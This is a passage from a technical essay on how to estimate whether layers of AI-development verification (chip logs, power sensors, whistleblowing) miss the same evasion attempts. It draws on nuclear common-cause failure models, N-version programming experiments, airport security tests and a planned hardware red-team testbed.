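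Part of the mismatch comes from how the two models treat time. Troffaes and colleagues assume that failures arrive at random moments and that repair is immediate. Without common causes, two components then never fail at exactly the same instant, so the rate of joint failure is zero. In a joint trial, both layers face the same attempt, so both can miss it even if their misses are independent.

### Layers that are not interchangeable

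A second obstacle is that alpha factors depend only on how many components failed, not which ones. In the 60-trial campaign, the six attempts that only A missed and the four that only B missed count as ten single failures.

Treating components as interchangeable makes sense for the groups that the model was designed for. An NRC report on modelling such groups describes their members as usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. Troffaes and colleagues keep the assumption because the formulas become much more complicated without it, but they note that analysts can relax it and sometimes have to, for example when components are in different states of health.

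The errors can be large when one layer is much better than the other. Suppose that in 100 trials A misses 30 attempts and B misses three, all of which A also misses. There are 30 failure events and three joint misses, so α_2 is 0.1 and the conversion formula gives a conditional miss probability of 18%. In fact, B missed 10% of the attempts that A missed, and A missed 100% of the attempts that B missed. The 18% figure matches neither rate and hides the second, which is the main practical finding.

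INL's method for mapping events from one group size to another also relies on interchangeability. No comparable method converts results for chip logs and power sensors into results for a stack that also has a whistleblower programme, so a campaign would have to test the larger stack.

### A separate probability for each step

For two unlike layers, a simple alternative is to follow each attempt through the layers in turn. It needs three probabilities:

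- a, the probability that A misses an attempt
- q, the probability that B misses an attempt that A has missed
- r, the probability that B misses an attempt that A has caught

q is the conditional miss probability. The layers are independent if q equals r, and they tend to miss the same attempts if q is larger than r. A and B need not have similar miss rates.

An attempt gets past both layers with probability a·q and past A alone with probability a(1 − q). Only B misses it with probability (1 − a)r, and neither does with probability (1 − a)(1 − r). If the trials are independent draws, the likelihood of the whole campaign is proportional to

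(a·q)^3 × [a(1 − q)]^6 × [(1 − a)r]^4 × [(1 − a)(1 − r)]^47

Collecting the terms for each probability gives

[a^9 × (1 − a)^51] × [q^3 × (1 − q)^6] × [r^4 × (1 − r)^47]

The likelihood splits into three factors, each containing one unknown. The first is the likelihood for 60 tests of A, the second for nine tests of B on attempts that A missed, and the third for 51 tests of B on attempts that A caught. If the three priors are independent beta distributions, the posteriors are too, and further test results can be included by adding their counts to the beta parameters.

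Choosing those priors well is a subject in itself, but for illustration an analyst might use Beta(1, 9) for a, Beta(1, 4) for q and Beta(1, 9) for r. These have means of 10%, 20% and 10%, so the analyst leans towards some dependence, with little confidence. The campaign changes them as follows:

| Probability | Prior | Misses added | Flags added | Posterior | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
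| a: A misses | Beta(1, 9) | 9 | 51 | Beta(10, 60) | 0.143 |
| q: B misses what A missed | Beta(1, 4) | 3 | 6 | Beta(4, 10) | 0.286 |
| r: B misses what A caught | Beta(1, 9) | 4 | 47 | Beta(5, 56) | 0.082 |

Because the posteriors for a and q are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means. The estimated joint miss probability is 0.143 × 0.286, or about 0.041, so roughly one attempt in 25 would get past both layers. Multiplying the layers' separate miss rates, 9 in 60 and 7 in 60, would give 0.15 × 0.117, or about 0.018, which is less than half the estimate from the joint record.

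The evidence for dependence is only suggestive. If A's nine misses and B's seven fell at random among the 60 trials, they would overlap three or more times in about 6% of cases. The probability that q exceeds r rises from 69% under the priors to 97% after the campaign. The size of the effect is much less certain, since the 90% credible interval for the joint miss rate runs from roughly 1% to 8%.

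### Using other tests and unfinished trials

Because the likelihood factorises, the analyst can also use results that do not cover both layers. Suppose another team runs 200 trials against A alone and A misses 24. If these are complete operations with the same mix of methods, the analyst can add the counts to the first factor. The mean for a falls from 14.3% to 12.6%, and the joint estimate falls to 3.6%. The estimate of q does not change, however many tests of A alone the analyst adds.

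A similar situation led reactor analysts to adopt alpha factors. Troffaes and colleagues explain that these analysts usually have much more data on failures of individual components than on joint failures. They therefore estimate the total failure rate from the individual data and the alpha factors from the joint data. The conditional model uses the two kinds of data in the same way, but it does not require the layers to be alike.

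A trial that the organisers stopped as soon as A flagged it contributes only a factor of (1 − a), because nobody knows what B would have done. If they stopped every trial that A flagged, they could still estimate the joint miss probability, which depends only on a and q. But they would learn nothing about r, which they need to calculate B's overall miss rate, a·q + (1 − a)r, and the dependence ratio. In the example, the posterior means give B an overall miss rate of 11.1% and a ratio of about 2.6, a little below the observed 2.9.

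The analyst can choose which layer to model first, and with so few data the choice slightly changes the result. If the analyst starts with B, using Beta(1, 9) for B's miss rate and Beta(1, 4) for the probability that A misses what B missed, the means become 8/70 and 4/12. The joint estimate is then 3.8% instead of 4.1%, because the two sets of priors encode slightly different assumptions about the pair.

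A single Dirichlet prior over the four possible outcomes would remove this discrepancy, but it would also tie the weights of the three beta priors together. If the prior for a is Beta(1, 9), it contains one imaginary miss by A. The prior for q could then count for only one trial, since q concerns only attempts that A misses. Separate priors let an analyst with good reasons for an opinion about q give it more weight.

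The number of probabilities grows quickly with the number of layers. A third layer adds four, one for each combination of results at the first two, which makes seven in total. Six layers need 63. A possible compromise is to let each layer's miss probability depend on how many earlier layers missed the attempt, but not on which ones. Three layers then need six probabilities and six layers need 21. However, this brings back some of the assumption of interchangeable layers that the conditional model was meant to avoid. It would be a poor choice if, say, the chip log and power sensors shared a supplier and the whistleblower programme did not.

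### What the borrowed prior does to the same campaign

An analyst could instead add the 13 failure events to INL's prior for pairs, Beta(0.469, 22.4). The posterior mean of α_2 is then (3 + 0.469) / (13 + 22.9), or about 0.097. This is less than half the 0.23 in the data, because the prior is equivalent to about 23 events and the campaign contributed only 13.

An α_2 of 0.097 gives a conditional miss probability of about 18%. Multiplying this by 13.3%, the average of the two layers' observed miss rates, gives a joint miss probability of about 2.4%. That is not much more than the 1.8% implied by independence, and less than half of the 5% of trials in which both layers failed. Using the reactor record has removed most of the observed dependence from the estimate, although the record contains no information about chip logs or power sensors.

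The conditional model also lowers the estimate, from 5% to 4.1%. But it does so through priors about the quantities in question, and the analyst can state and defend those priors.

### Weak alerts and late detections

So far we have assumed that every layer either flags an attempt or misses it, but some outcomes are ambiguous. Reactor analysts have the same difficulty with pumps that ran badly, and they handle it with *impact vectors*. An impact vector is a list of weights that spreads one ambiguous event over the possible numbers of failed components. For a pair of components, the vector (0, 0.5, 0.5) gives no weight to zero failures, half to one failure and half to two.

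The NRC's scheme builds the vector from three kinds of judgement, each expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A *degradation value* for each component describes how close it came to complete failure. A *timing factor* describes how confident the analyst is that the failures were close enough together to count as simultaneous, and a *shared-cause factor* describes how confident the analyst is that they had one cause. A failure is complete when every number is 1.

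Let d_A and d_B be the degradation values of two components, and let w be the timing factor multiplied by the shared-cause factor. The event then counts as

- w·d_A·d_B joint failures
- w·[d_A(1 − d_B) + d_B(1 − d_A)] + (1 − w)(d_A + d_B) single failures

This scheme can handle a weak alert. Suppose that in one of the campaign's three joint misses the power sensors produced an alert, but one of such low priority that an inspector might have ignored it. The chip log clearly missed the attempt, so d_A is 1. If the coder thinks an inspector would have been equally likely to ignore the alert or act on it, d_B is 0.5. Both layers faced the same attempt and w is 1, so the attempt counts as half a joint miss and half a single miss.

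The value 0.5 has to mean a probability that the layer missed the attempt, not partial credit for a good try. The organisers could measure this probability by mixing the alert into the ordinary workload of ten inspectors who know nothing about the trial. If seven dismissed it, d_B would be 0.7.

When the layers differ, the analyst should also record which layer missed. Here the half count for a single miss goes to A, so the campaign now has 2.5 joint misses, 6.5 misses by A only and 4 by B only. The next table shows the effect.

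| Quantity | All three joint misses count in full | One joint miss counts as half |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean of a | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Mean of q | 28.6% | 25.0% |
| Joint miss probability | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| Product of the observed separate miss rates | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| Observed α_2 | 0.231 | 0.192 |
| α_2 with the borrowed reactor prior | 0.097 | 0.083 |

One doubtful alert lowers the estimated joint miss probability by half a percentage point. If the coder had counted the alert as a proper flag, the estimate would have fallen by a full point, to 3.1%. With so few joint misses, the coding rules can matter about as much as another month of trials, so the organisers should write them down first.

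Fractional counts are a shortcut for calculating the posterior for q twice, once with the alert counted as a miss and once as a flag, and averaging the two distributions. Both methods give a mean of 25%, but the averaged distribution is about 5% wider because it includes the coder's uncertainty about what happened. The difference hardly matters for one event, but if many trials were ambiguous, the analyst should average the distributions, or at least report the results with all the doubtful cases counted one way and then the other.

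Late detections belong in the layer's degradation value rather than the timing factor, because the doubt is whether the layer detected the violation in any useful sense. The timing factor exists because two pumps may fail weeks apart, leaving an analyst unsure whether both would have been out of action when they were needed. In a joint trial both layers respond to the same attempt, so the timing factor is 1 by design.

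If the organisers set a limit of 30 days and the power sensors flagged the operation on day 33, the late flag counts as a miss and d_B is 1. If there was no agreed limit, the coder has to estimate the chance that the flag would have come too late for inspectors to respond. If that chance is 30%, an attempt that A missed would count as 0.3 of a joint miss and 0.7 of a miss by A only.

### Joint misses with no obvious common cause

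The shared-cause factor causes more trouble. Suppose in one joint miss the red team got past the chip log through a software flaw, while the power sensors failed because they were out of calibration. These look like separate faults, but the same contractor installed and maintained both systems, and careless work could explain both faults. A coder following the NRC's scheme might set the shared-cause factor at 0.5. With d_A and d_B both equal to 1, the trial would then count as half a joint miss plus half a single miss for each layer, or one and a half events in total.

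Splitting an event makes sense for pumps, because two unrelated failures are separate events that happened to appear in the same report. But the red team made only one attempt, and there is no doubt that both layers missed it. Splitting that attempt adds fractions of two trials that never took place, one in which only A missed the violation and one in which only B did. In the 60-trial campaign, this would reduce the estimated joint miss probability from 4.1% to 3.5%.

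The scheme deliberately excludes coincidences from α_2, because reactor models represent combinations of independent failures separately and add them back when calculating the risk to the whole plant. An analyst who applied the shared-cause factor to verification layers would also have to add the probability of a chance joint miss to that of a common-cause one. For layers that often miss, the chance probability could easily be the larger of the two. It is simpler to count every joint miss in full, whatever its explanation, and estimate the total directly.

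The judgement about causes is still worth recording in a separate column of the log, because it helps in deciding what to repair. Replacing the contractor might prevent joint misses caused by careless maintenance, but not those in which two unrelated weaknesses coincided by chance. However, three joint misses are too few to support a separate estimate for each cause.

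## What have joint tests of redundant systems found?

No one has yet published results from a joint campaign against AI verification layers. But engineers have run joint tests on other redundant systems, and the largest and best recorded were on software.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program for the same task, a computer runs all the versions, and a majority vote decides the output. The method only works well if the versions fail on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether they do.

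Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the mistakes that several students shared. All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs, and the experimenters recorded which programs failed on each input. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

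Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the failures had been independent, only about 127 inputs would have defeated two or more programs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

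Their published counts also give the joint failure rate for pairs of programs. An input on which k programs fail adds one joint failure to each of k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Adding these up and dividing by the 351 possible pairs gives 13 joint failures per million inputs for the average pair, about 36 times the 0.36 expected under independence. If either program in a pair could raise the alarm alone, as a verification layer can, the average pair would fail about 54 times less often than the average program. That is a large improvement, but under independence the pair would fail about 1,900 times less often.

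The pairs differed enormously. The table uses Knight and Leveson's counts for five pairs, each with one program from each university.

| Programs | Inputs on which each failed | Joint failures | Expected if independent | Dependence ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 and 12 | 2,297 and 427 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| 3 and 22 | 2,297 and 9,656 | 52 | 22 | 2.3 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 325 | 2.2 | 151 |
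| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 323 | 0.30 | 1,068 |
| 7 and 12 | 71 and 427 | 71 | 0.03 | 2,342 |

Program 20 failed on every input that defeated program 8, so anyone already running program 8 would have gained nothing by adding program 20. Program 8 failed on 35% of the inputs that defeated program 20. A model that treated the 27 programs as interchangeable would put both rates at 1.8%, the same as for any other pair.

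The faults behind these failures were a poor guide to which programs would fail together. Four students made the same mistake about comparing angles. It caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but made two or more of them fail on the same input only eight times. Knight and Leveson later found that many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. Someone who had only read the code would have overestimated dependence in the first case and underestimated it in the second, which is a good reason to count joint misses from test results rather than infer them from their supposed causes.

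We can learn little about verification from the ratios themselves. All 27 programs solved the same problem using the same data, and some inputs were probably hard for everyone, whereas a chip log and a whistleblower programme provide information about different things. Ratios in the hundreds are also possible only when failures are very rare. But separate development is weak evidence of independence in verification too. Programs written at different universities still shared faults, so using different vendors or national teams might not prevent shared faults in verification equipment either.

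### The argument over the method

Algirdas Avizienis, who helped propose N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the students who wrote the programs had followed no rigorous development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that better-run experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had found hardly any identical faults. In one of those experiments, programmers removed 82 faults from six programs before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

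About five years after first presenting their results, the experimenters responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They said their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment that published failure rates. The 200 tests were only an entry check, they explained, and the students had already tested their own programs. They also argued that counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. As far as they could tell, nobody at UCLA had tested for independence.

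Their best evidence was a later experiment led by NASA, in which four universities produced 20 programs using a method close to the one the critics recommended. The team, which included one of the critics, John Kelly, ran them on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The average program failed on 0.6% of inputs and the average group of three, deciding by majority vote, failed on 0.02%, so redundancy again helped a good deal.

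The critics may still have been right that a stricter development process weakens dependence. Knight and Leveson replied that nobody had tested this in a controlled experiment that applied two development methods to the same problem. The same gap exists in verification, where it is much easier to propose that different suppliers or sensors will make layers more independent than to measure by how much.

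### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 entry tests. On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

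Most of these failures came from one geometrical mistake. Two of the launch conditions require the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. In 121 of the 210 pairs where both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. These exact matches were only slightly less common in pairs from different agent systems (55%) than in pairs from the same system (65%).

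This matters for the proposal to have AI agents audit several verification layers, because buying the agents from different companies might do little to keep them from missing the same problems. However, Ron and colleagues tested only one specification, and writing a geometry program is a very different task from reading chip logs.

Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which the researchers consider strong evidence that N-version programming is useful. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each, much closer to the 131 with voting, so voting did much less against the mistake that many of them shared.

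Ron and colleagues' counts also show that a dependence ratio can mislead on its own. In each programming language, 419 inputs caused at least two programs to fail. That was 17 times the number expected under independence for Python, 85 times for Rust and 155 times for Pascal. The ratios differed because the programs' separate failure rates differed. When they pooled all the languages, the ratio dropped to 3.7.

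Ron and colleagues found that two conditions in the specification for Knight and Leveson's experiment were ambiguous about how to measure an angle, and some programs failed for that reason. Knight and Leveson had believed that none of the shared faults came from ambiguities in the specification. Verification layers similarly share the text of the agreement, so if it defines a prohibited training run vaguely, every layer may overlook the same kind of run.

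### What the separate records add

Few assessors can run a million tests, and many will see no joint failures. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2002), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems*, asked whether it helps in that case to know how often each system failed alone. Their example is a pair of separately written programs, called channels, that monitor an industrial plant. Either channel can shut the plant down, so the plant keeps running in a dangerous situation only if both fail. Two verification layers work the same way if a flag from either triggers an inspection.

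One analysis compared an assessor who records only whether both channels failed with one who records each channel's result. If the prior is a Dirichlet distribution over the four possible outcomes, the two assessors reach the same conclusion about joint failure. The Dirichlet updating rule for joint failure uses only the number of joint failures and the total number of tests, so it makes no difference how the remaining tests divide among the other three outcomes.

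In the invented 60-trial campaign, the separate beta priors gave a joint miss probability of 4.1%. If A had caught the six attempts that only it missed, the estimate would have been 2.9%. A Dirichlet prior with the same average joint miss probability and the weight of ten trials would give 4.6% in both cases. An analyst who chose the Dirichlet prior for convenience would therefore lose the information from attempts that only one layer missed.

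Littlewood and colleagues then tried other priors. In one set of hypothetical examples, channel A is known from long experience to fail on one demand in 1,000 and channel B on one in 2,000. Only the probability that both fail on the same demand is uncertain. This joint probability can be at most 500 per million, because B fails at that rate. One prior is spread evenly from 0 to 500 per million. The other has almost the same average but is concentrated around 250. The table gives the median estimate of the joint failure probability, per million demands, after 10,000 tests.

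| Test results | Even prior, joint record only | Even prior, all records | Concentrated prior, joint record only | Concentrated prior, all records |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A fails 10 times, B 5, never together | 70 | 50 | 215 | 188 |
| The same totals, 1 joint failure | 155 | 120 | 228 | 210 |
| The same totals, 3 joint failures | 300 | 283 | 251 | 255 |
| The same totals, 5 joint failures | 375 | 440 | 271 | 304 |
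| Neither channel ever fails | 70 | 420 | 215 | 278 |

The separate records help a little. With the even prior, they lower the median from 70 to 50 per million when the channels never fail together, and raise it from 375 to 440 when all five of B's failures are joint. The choice of prior matters far more. With complete records and no joint failures, the median is 50 per million with the even prior and 188 with the other. B failed in only five of the 10,000 tests, and those five contain most of the information about overlap.

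Littlewood and colleagues interpret the absence of joint failures as a sign of negative correlation because, they say, independent channels would have produced about 2.5. This appears to be a mistake. The 2.5 comes from their priors, which assume that about half of B's failures are shared. Independence predicts 10 × 5 / 10,000, or 0.005 joint failures, so even independent channels would almost never fail together in such a test. The figures in the table do not depend on this interpretation, but it shows how easily a pessimistic prior can be mistaken for the independence baseline.

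In the last row, neither channel fails in 10,000 tests, yet with the even prior the median rises from 250 before the tests to 420 after them, even though a clean record should be reassuring. This happens because the assessor has fixed each channel's failure rate in advance, so under the model, only overlap between the channels' failures can account for the lack of failures. At those rates, a record this clean has a probability below one in 20,000, so a sensible assessor would doubt the rates instead.

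A red-team analyst could make the same mistake by fixing each layer's miss rate from earlier bench tests. If complete operations proved easier to catch than the bench tests suggested, the model would treat the shortfall in misses as evidence of dependence. The conditional model avoids this problem because it estimates the layers' miss rates from the campaign data, together with its other parameters.

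Littlewood and colleagues also tried fixing the channels' failure rates at their highest plausible values to be conservative. In an example with 4,000 tests, 20 failures by channel A, 15 by channel B and no joint failures, the 95th percentile for the joint failure probability was 0.33%, against 0.07% with the full prior. Fixing the rates gave a more pessimistic estimate in all the typical cases they examined, but they could not establish the general conditions under which it would.

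They mention that the two channels of a real shutdown system might read different physical quantities, such as pressure and temperature. Such a system would be a closer analogy to a chip log paired with a power sensor than 27 programs given identical inputs are. The numbers they use are hypothetical, so they illustrate how to reason about such a pair but don't measure how dependent it would be.

### Undercover tests at airports

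In all these tests the inputs were random or hypothetical, and nobody was trying to make both systems fail. Airport security tests are closer to red teaming. Undercover staff from the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) try to get simulated bombs and weapons past checkpoint machines and the officers who operate them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has reviewed these tests several times.

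GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008) covers national tests from 2002 to 2007 in which testers tried to carry an item through a whole checkpoint. If an officer found the item, the tester stopped and the test counted as a pass; otherwise it counted as a failure. The TSA's database recorded the overall result and some of the inspectors' observations, but it did not systematically record whether the officer, the procedure or the equipment was at fault.

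One rule would have especially distorted an estimate of dependence. Inspectors declared a test invalid when they concluded that an item had got through because a machine failed to sound an alarm. Officials explained that the simulated bomb might have been badly made, in which case the machine was right not to react. But if the machine missed the item and an officer then found it, the test still counted as a pass. The rule therefore removed joint misses from the record but kept cases in which one layer caught what the other had missed, so the layers would have looked more independent than they were. A red team that doubts its own forged chip logs would do better to check them before the trial than to discard trials afterwards.

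The inspectors chose airports by risk of attack, not by probability sampling. GAO therefore regarded the results as a snapshot that could reveal weaknesses but not measure how well the whole system performed.

By the time GAO published *Aviation Security* (2019), the TSA's inspection office had begun choosing airports at random within size categories, having statisticians help design the tests, and writing down in advance which results it would exclude. For one type of bomb hidden in carry-on luggage, it ran 280 tests at larger airports. The data sheets could include details such as the make of X-ray machine and whether the officer stopped the belt to look at the bag. GAO found that the two reports completed under this process gave good information about weaknesses in screening, and the design let the office apply its findings to airports it had not visited. The findings still concern particular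 devices hidden in particular ways. A detection rate for bombs in luggage wouldn't apply to a weapon under someone's clothes, and similarly a miss rate for forged chip logs would reveal little about secret data centres.

A second TSA office tested only how well officers followed procedures. Its testers recorded the exact step at which an officer went wrong, which is close to a layer-by-layer log. They also had to say whether the underlying cause was a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill or a failure to take the step seriously. In most of the failures GAO observed, they chose the same cause, which they said was their default after ruling out the other two. So testers could record where a defence failed more consistently than why it failed.

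That office also had visiting teams from headquarters repeat tests that local staff had run. GAO compared the results using about 12,000 tests from the 2017 financial year and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. Local teams reported higher detection rates at checkpoints in all three six-month periods. GAO saw likely reasons at two airports. At one, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests. At the other, an officer said that staff recognised the bag because testers used the same one each time.

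The detection rates from the airport screening audits are classified, so outsiders cannot calculate how often officers miss what the machines have missed. The audits are useful mainly as a guide to running a red-team campaign that tests people and equipment together. Even as a guide they are limited, because airport officers work beside the machines and expect to look for bombs, whereas a whistleblower has to find out about a violation and decide to report it. A realistic test of whistleblowing would need staff who believed the violation was real.

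### Where AI verification stands

In May 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers to discuss how outsiders could verify claims about AI development. The agenda, *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026), included the open question of which red-teaming frameworks and test datasets the field needed. According to the organisers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), many of the methods discussed were not ready for use at scale.

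Amodo has graded progress on one family of methods, which check declared work by recomputing samples of it. According to Lucid Computing, the assessment found that physical security, audits, and the security of the servers that would do the recomputing were not on track, and that red teaming of recomputation had not started.

Lucid plans to fill this gap with a testbed within 18 months, but it has no results yet. The first version would add verification equipment to two servers with eight H100 AI chips each, in a government-funded research institute that runs real workloads. The equipment would check where the chips are, what work they do and which model they have loaded. The institute would write the test plan without showing it to Lucid in advance, and its red team would try to forge attestations, falsify power readings, hide network traffic and tamper with the hardware. Both sides would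 agree on publication rules before testing begins and would publish negative results too.

The plan would meet several of the conditions for a useful joint test, since one red team would attack a complete system on working hardware. It could measure dependence only if the red team logged each layer's result separately. In Lucid's design, one component compares the chip, power and network signals with the declared work and issues a single receipt, so recording only whether the receipt revealed the violation would give the joint result but not the results of the separate layers. Lucid's announced targets include estimating computation from power use to within 10%, detecting any unauthorised move of the chips and repairing every serious vulnerability found, but none of these is a joint miss rate. The repairs would also change the layers, so analysts would have to separate trials run before a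 repair from those run after it.

Lucid acknowledges that 16 chips are far from a frontier cluster and that the system could not detect computing on undeclared hardware. The testbed also has no whistleblower programme, staff interviews or intelligence service. A complete log from the testbed could provide the first measurement of dependence between chip attestation and power sensors, but the dependence between chip attestation and whistleblowing would still have to be estimated by judgement.

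## Where should the prior come from?

In the hypothetical campaign of 60 trials, layer A missed nine attempts. Only those nine provide evidence on q, the probability that layer B misses an attempt that A has missed. With so few cases, the estimate of q depends heavily on the prior. Choosing a prior also means deciding which other systems, if any, are similar enough to a pair of verification layers for their records to inform it.

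### Borrowing from reactors

The easiest prior to obtain is INL's generic one for pairs of reactor components. Using it assumes that two layers behave like a pair drawn at random from all the pumps, valves, strainers and generators in the database. That would be a strong assumption even for a new kind of pump. *Developing Component-Specific Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Zhang, Atwood and Ma, 2023) gives INL's separate priors for five types of component, whose means for pairs differ by a factor of 12. The last column of the table shows the result of adding the invented campaign's 13 failure events, three of them joint misses, to each prior.

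| Component type | Common-cause events | Prior mean of α_2 | Prior weight s | α_2 after the invented campaign |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Generators | 15 | 0.008 | 62 | 0.05 |
| Other equipment | 33 | 0.009 | 52 | 0.05 |
| Pumps | 47 | 0.011 | 43 | 0.06 |
| Valves | 123 | 0.035 | 13 | 0.13 |
| Strainers | 51 | 0.097 | 4 | 0.20 |

The first three priors each give an estimate below the independence baseline of 0.07, even though the campaign recorded almost three times as many joint misses as expected by chance.

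The weights make this worse because, as with the generic priors, they come from the fitting method rather than the amount of evidence. The generator prior is based on 15 common-cause events but has the weight of 62 failure events, while the valve prior is based on 123 common-cause events but has the weight of only 13 failure events.

The choice of prior matters little for a component with many recorded failures. Motor-operated valves have about 176 failure events, and Zhang and colleagues get an α_2 of 0.0036 with the generic prior and 0.0037 with the valve prior. Travelling screens, which filter debris out of a plant's cooling water, have about 18 events, and the corresponding estimates are 0.15 and 0.27. A red-team campaign would be much closer to the travelling screens than to the valves.

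Strainers also suggest why the types differ so much. Wishart and colleagues link plugging mainly to extreme environmental stress, such as a surge of debris, which can reach every strainer at once. An evasion attempt also reaches every layer at once, so strainers may be the best analogy in the database. But an analyst can't work out from debris whether q for a chip log and a power sensor should be 10% or 50%.

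### Borrowing from similar systems

Another option is to use the record of a more similar system and adjust it for the known differences. This assumes the analyst knows how large the adjustment should be. American nuclear plants tried this for the portable pumps and generators they keep for extreme external events. Some of these had hardly ever run, so a plant owners' group took failure rates for similar installed equipment and multiplied the means and standard deviations by four.

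Gentillon, Atwood and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Weakly Informed Priors for FLEX Data*, reviewed the method for the NRC and found no attempt to validate the multiplier. They suggested testing it on the portable equipment that had good data. In their data summary, medium-voltage diesel generators failed to start 67 times in 2,346 attempts, about ten times the rate for installed generators. Medium-voltage combustion-turbine generators failed six times in 158 attempts, a lower rate than the installed ones. A multiplier of four is therefore too low for the diesel generators and too high for the combustion-turbine generators.

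Verification has no such closely related system yet. The N-version programs that Knight and Leveson tested are one candidate, but in their data the probability that one program failed, given that another had, ranged from below 1% to 100% across pairs. A prior that reflected that spread would be nearly flat. If the first joint campaigns test several pairs of layers, analysts could build a prior from some pairs and check it against the others, as the reviewers proposed for the generators.

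### Asking experts

The operators of Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors have a similar shortage of comparable data. Rowlands and El-Shanawany (2014), in *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models*, explain that many of these reactors' components appear in neither the American nor the international database. The fleet is small, and a preliminary analysis of its own record gave estimates of zero for every alpha factor from α_3 upwards.

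British analysts had traditionally relied on structured judgement instead. In the Unified Partial Method, an analyst scores a system in eight categories, including physical separation, operator interaction and safety culture, and the scores determine the estimated fraction of failures that will disable the whole group. A similar scheme for verification could score two layers on shared suppliers, software and staff. The method's main advantage is that it needs no failure data. However, its designers set the weights by analysing electrical systems and talking to engineers, so anyone who uses it elsewhere assumes that each defence matters as much there. Rowlands and El-Shanawany report that the method gave much higher joint failure probabilities than plant data did in one comparison, and that another study recommended changing three of the weights.

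Experts can also state a prior directly. In *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference*, Evans, Guttman and Li (2017) ask the expert for a range virtually certain to contain the true value, and for the most likely value within it. An algorithm then finds the matching distribution. A range of 25% to 75% with a most likely value of 50% gives Beta(12, 12).

Those modest-sounding limits imply a Beta(12, 12) prior for q, which would count as much as 24 attempts that A had missed, and the campaign produced only nine. The posterior mean would be 45%, although B missed only a third of the nine. It would be sensible to show experts the weight that their limits imply before accepting the prior. A related problem, according to psychological research cited by Gentillon and colleagues, is that people tend to start from a single best guess and add too little uncertainty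 around it.

### Vague priors

An analyst who thinks no other system is comparable may prefer a prior that adds as little information as possible. This works reasonably well for two layers. Two standard vague priors, the flat prior Beta(1, 1) and the Jeffreys prior Beta(0.5, 0.5), give posterior means for q of 36% and 35%, respectively.

With more layers, vague priors imply strong assumptions. A flat prior for four layers gives each possible number of misses the same average probability, which implies that, on average, three quarters of failure events involve more than one layer. The effect is clearest for outcomes that have never occurred. Troffaes and colleagues use an example from Kelly and Atwood's *Finding A Minimally Informative Dirichlet Prior Using Least Squares*, in which a group of four components had 36 failure events. Of these, 35 involved one component, one involved two, and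 none involved three or four.

The next table shows several priors updated with this record. The "informed" priors have means of 0.95, 0.03, 0.015 and 0.005 for one to four failures. The last column gives the result of putting the four estimates into the conversion formula for alpha factors.

| Prior | α_1 | α_2 | α_3 | α_4 | If one has failed, chance that all have |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
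| Flat, s = 4 | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 8.5% |
| Jeffreys, s = 2 | 0.934 | 0.039 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 4.8% |
| INL generic, s = 93 | 0.977 | 0.018 | 0.0031 | 0.0018 | 0.7% |
| Informed, s = 10 | 0.967 | 0.028 | 0.0033 | 0.0011 | 0.4% |
| Informed, s = 2 | 0.971 | 0.028 | 0.0008 | 0.0003 | 0.1% |

The Jeffreys row corrects a slip by Troffaes and colleagues, who print a weight of 4 and means of 0.125 for four outcomes. Those means add up to 0.5, but they should add up to 1. The correct prior has a weight of 2 and a mean of 0.25 for each outcome.

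The estimate of α_1 is between 0.90 and 0.98 under all five priors. For α_4, the highest estimate is about 95 times the lowest, because only the prior provides information about quadruple failures. A stack of verification layers has the same problem, since its most important estimate is for an outcome that may never occur in a short red-team campaign.

To simplify a calculation with 14 hypothetical failure events, Rowlands and El-Shanawany gave each of the four alpha factors its own flat Beta(1, 1) prior. The posterior means added up to 112% instead of 100%, because the prior means were 50% each, or 200% in total. A Dirichlet prior avoids this by treating the alpha factors together.

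### Using a set of priors

Troffaes and colleagues called the variation in such estimates "somewhat alarming" and proposed using many priors at once. In their version of the *imprecise Dirichlet model*, the analyst sets lower and upper limits on each prior mean t_k and on the prior weight s. The analyst then updates every Dirichlet prior within those limits and reports the lowest and highest posterior means. This assumes less about comparability than a single prior does, because the analyst can include the records of several related systems that may not be comparable, without deciding which is right.

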